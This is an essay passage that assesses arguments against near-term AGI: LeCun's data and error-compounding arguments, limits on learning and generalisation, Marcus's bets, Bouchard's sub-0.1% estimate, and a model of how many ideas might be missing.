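The fourth miss is Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. He had said only that they might, and plenty of programmers were using agents by the end of that year, so another judge could score it more generously. This ledger is deliberately limited to the loudest predictions, which are probably worse than average. One hit in five is a fair reason to discount a date from someone who also sells the product, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of AI forecasting in general.

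### Are language models the wrong path?

In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academic researchers. 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Skeptics often quote this figure, but the question was only about whether current approaches would work and didn't mention a date.

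In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of researchers thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% thought AGI already exists or will within five years. Those add up to 118.4%, so at least 18.4% must have said both, and they expect the missing breakthrough to come soon.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta until late 2025, belongs near this group. He doesn't think language models can reach human-level intelligence, and has started a company to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. In one argument, he compares a language model with a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has seen about $10^{14}$ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large model. One person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text, yet a model trained on it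 often fails to understand objects as the child does.

The argument explains well why AI is worse at laundry than at algebra. It is weaker as an argument about intelligence in general, because children who are blind from birth receive almost none of those bytes and still grow up to reason as well as sighted people. Perhaps touch and movement can substitute for sight, but then the number of bytes isn't what matters. Companies can also train models on video.

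LeCun also argues that a system which produces its answer one word at a time will drift off course. If each step has a small independent chance $e$ of a fatal mistake, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.1\%$, a model completes a thousand steps only 37% of the time. But the argument is weak because it treats every mistake as fatal. If the model corrects nine mistakes out of ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.01% and it completes the thousand steps 90% of the time. Under this formula, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about $0.69/e$ steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can do. METR's task horizon has doubled many times since LeCun began making the argument, which suggests that error rates have been falling steadily and haven't levelled off.

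LeCun has said that human-level AI might be possible within about a decade if his own approach works, so his criticism of language models isn't a prediction of a long timeline.

### Learning from little, learning on the job, and generalising

Other doubters point to abilities that language models lack. Their simplest complaint is that the models learn inefficiently. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while developers were already training large models on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2024, about 150,000 times as many.

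One reply is that inefficient learning doesn't matter if the data exist, because a company trains a model once and runs millions of copies. That holds for programming and law, where people have written a great deal down, but not for the feel of a shirt in a robot's fingers or for a new field with twelve papers. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarises an expert panel's view that scaling is running into limits of data and computing power, and that developers are turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. So the shortage is real, but developers have already found a partial way around it. The panel also says that hardly anyone predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be in 2026.

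The second complaint is that models don't keep learning, because their weights stay fixed after training. A new employee usually improves a little after being corrected, whereas a model needs the same correction again. Retraining a model on each new lesson is difficult because all its knowledge shares the same weights, so changing them to store one thing can damage another. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting.

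Developers mostly work around this by giving models notes to read. A model that can take in a million tokens at once has room for about 750,000 words. If an employee reads and hears 20,000 words on a working day, that is less than two months of experience, so the model has to choose what to write down. Notes help, as OpenAI found when better memory management tripled a model's score on unfamiliar games, but it is less clear whether they can replace practice. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by having each new student read the last student's notes, without anybody getting to practice. Patel still guessed in 2025 that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by about 2032. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, who also stresses continual learning, said around the same time that AGI was about a decade away.

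The third complaint, weak generalisation, is the one Gary Marcus has pressed for longest. He argues that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training data but fail unpredictably on others, and that they need to be combined with explicit rules. In June 2025 researchers at Apple published results that seemed to support him. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks from peg to peg without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy collapsed at around eight to ten, even when the researchers gave them the method.

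A stack of $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Critics pointed out that the longest solutions didn't fit in the space the models had for their answers, and that the same models could easily write a program to solve the puzzle. The space limit can't explain failures at ten disks, because those solutions do fit. LeCun's formula might explain them, since a 0.1% chance of a slip at each move would ruin about two attempts in three. A person solving the puzzle in their head would slip too, but would probably notice. The study is decent evidence that the models of early 2025 were error-prone at long mechanical tasks, and weaker evidence that they couldn't follow a rule.

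In late 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from turning published proofs into a form a computer can check, where progress has been rapid, to writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, which no AI has done. Marcus could easily win, but that would show only that he was right about the 2020s, which is a much weaker claim than that AGI is a century away.

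### Less than one in a thousand

Yarrow Bouchard has given the lowest odds of near-term AGI. In October 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI by late 2032 at significantly below 0.1%, and was more than 95% confident of this. Besides the complaints above, Bouchard argued that benchmarks reward what software can grade automatically, and that AI had produced little measurable gain in productivity. In one METR trial, experienced programmers were 19% slower with it. Bouchard concluded that language models would run out of room to improve, and that a new approach couldn't go from first idea to finished AGI in seven years.

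The number is hard to defend even if all of that is sound. Suppose Bouchard is right to be 95% sure that the chance is tiny, say 0.05%. In the remaining 5% of cases the argument contains some mistake, and the chance might be 10%. The overall chance is then

$$0.95 \times 0.0005 + 0.05 \times 0.10 \approx 0.55\%$$

which is more than five times the stated limit. To stay under 0.1%, AGI by 2032 would have to be only about 1% likely even if the argument is wrong. A person can believe that, but it requires a second argument.

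One commenter disputed the seven-year claim by pointing to language models. In 2018 there were only a paper or two about the modern kind, and it would have sounded absurd to predict that within seven years they would win mathematics medals and pass doctoral exams in every field. The commenter doesn't think language models will become AGI either, and guessed a date somewhat after 2032, but thought nobody could be so sure how fast the next approach would develop. Bouchard reasonably answered that even a lot of progress in seven years might not be enough.

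Bouchard also said that language models had produced no new scientific or theoretical insight and would fail at a video game they had never seen. Both claims were fair in October 2025. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra was doing fairly well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, and mathematicians were arguing about how much credit an AI deserved for new theorems. Someone who used those tests to argue that human-level AI was far off should shorten their forecast more than slightly when models start to pass them. The productivity argument has held up better, because the economic effects remain hard to find outside programming.

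### From missing ideas to centuries

Most of these doubters have given dates within a decade or two, or no date at all. Muehlhauser noticed in 2016 that when he persuaded people that one of their reasons was mistaken, their estimates hardly moved, so they may not have based their estimates on the reasons they gave.

Someone could still build a long timeline out of the same complaints by assuming that many ideas are missing. Suppose each takes 15 years to find on average. One missing idea puts AGI in about 2041. Ten ideas that researchers can only find one after another take 150 years, which gives 2176. If ten teams can look for all ten at once, and each discovery is equally likely in any year, the average wait for the last one is

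$$15\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10}\right) \approx 44 \text{ years}$$

or about 2070. So a wait of centuries requires the ideas to be numerous and to depend on one another, which is close to what Hanson and Brooks believe. The complaints about language models give three or four candidates, and researchers are already working on all of them at the same time.

AI might also shorten the search for a new approach. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023, and that an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. Even if language models never become AGI, they could help people find an approach that leads to it. But finding one depends on judging which questions are worth asking, and METR's staff found models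 poor at this. If they stay poor at it, they will speed up experiments, but finding new ideas will take about as long as before.
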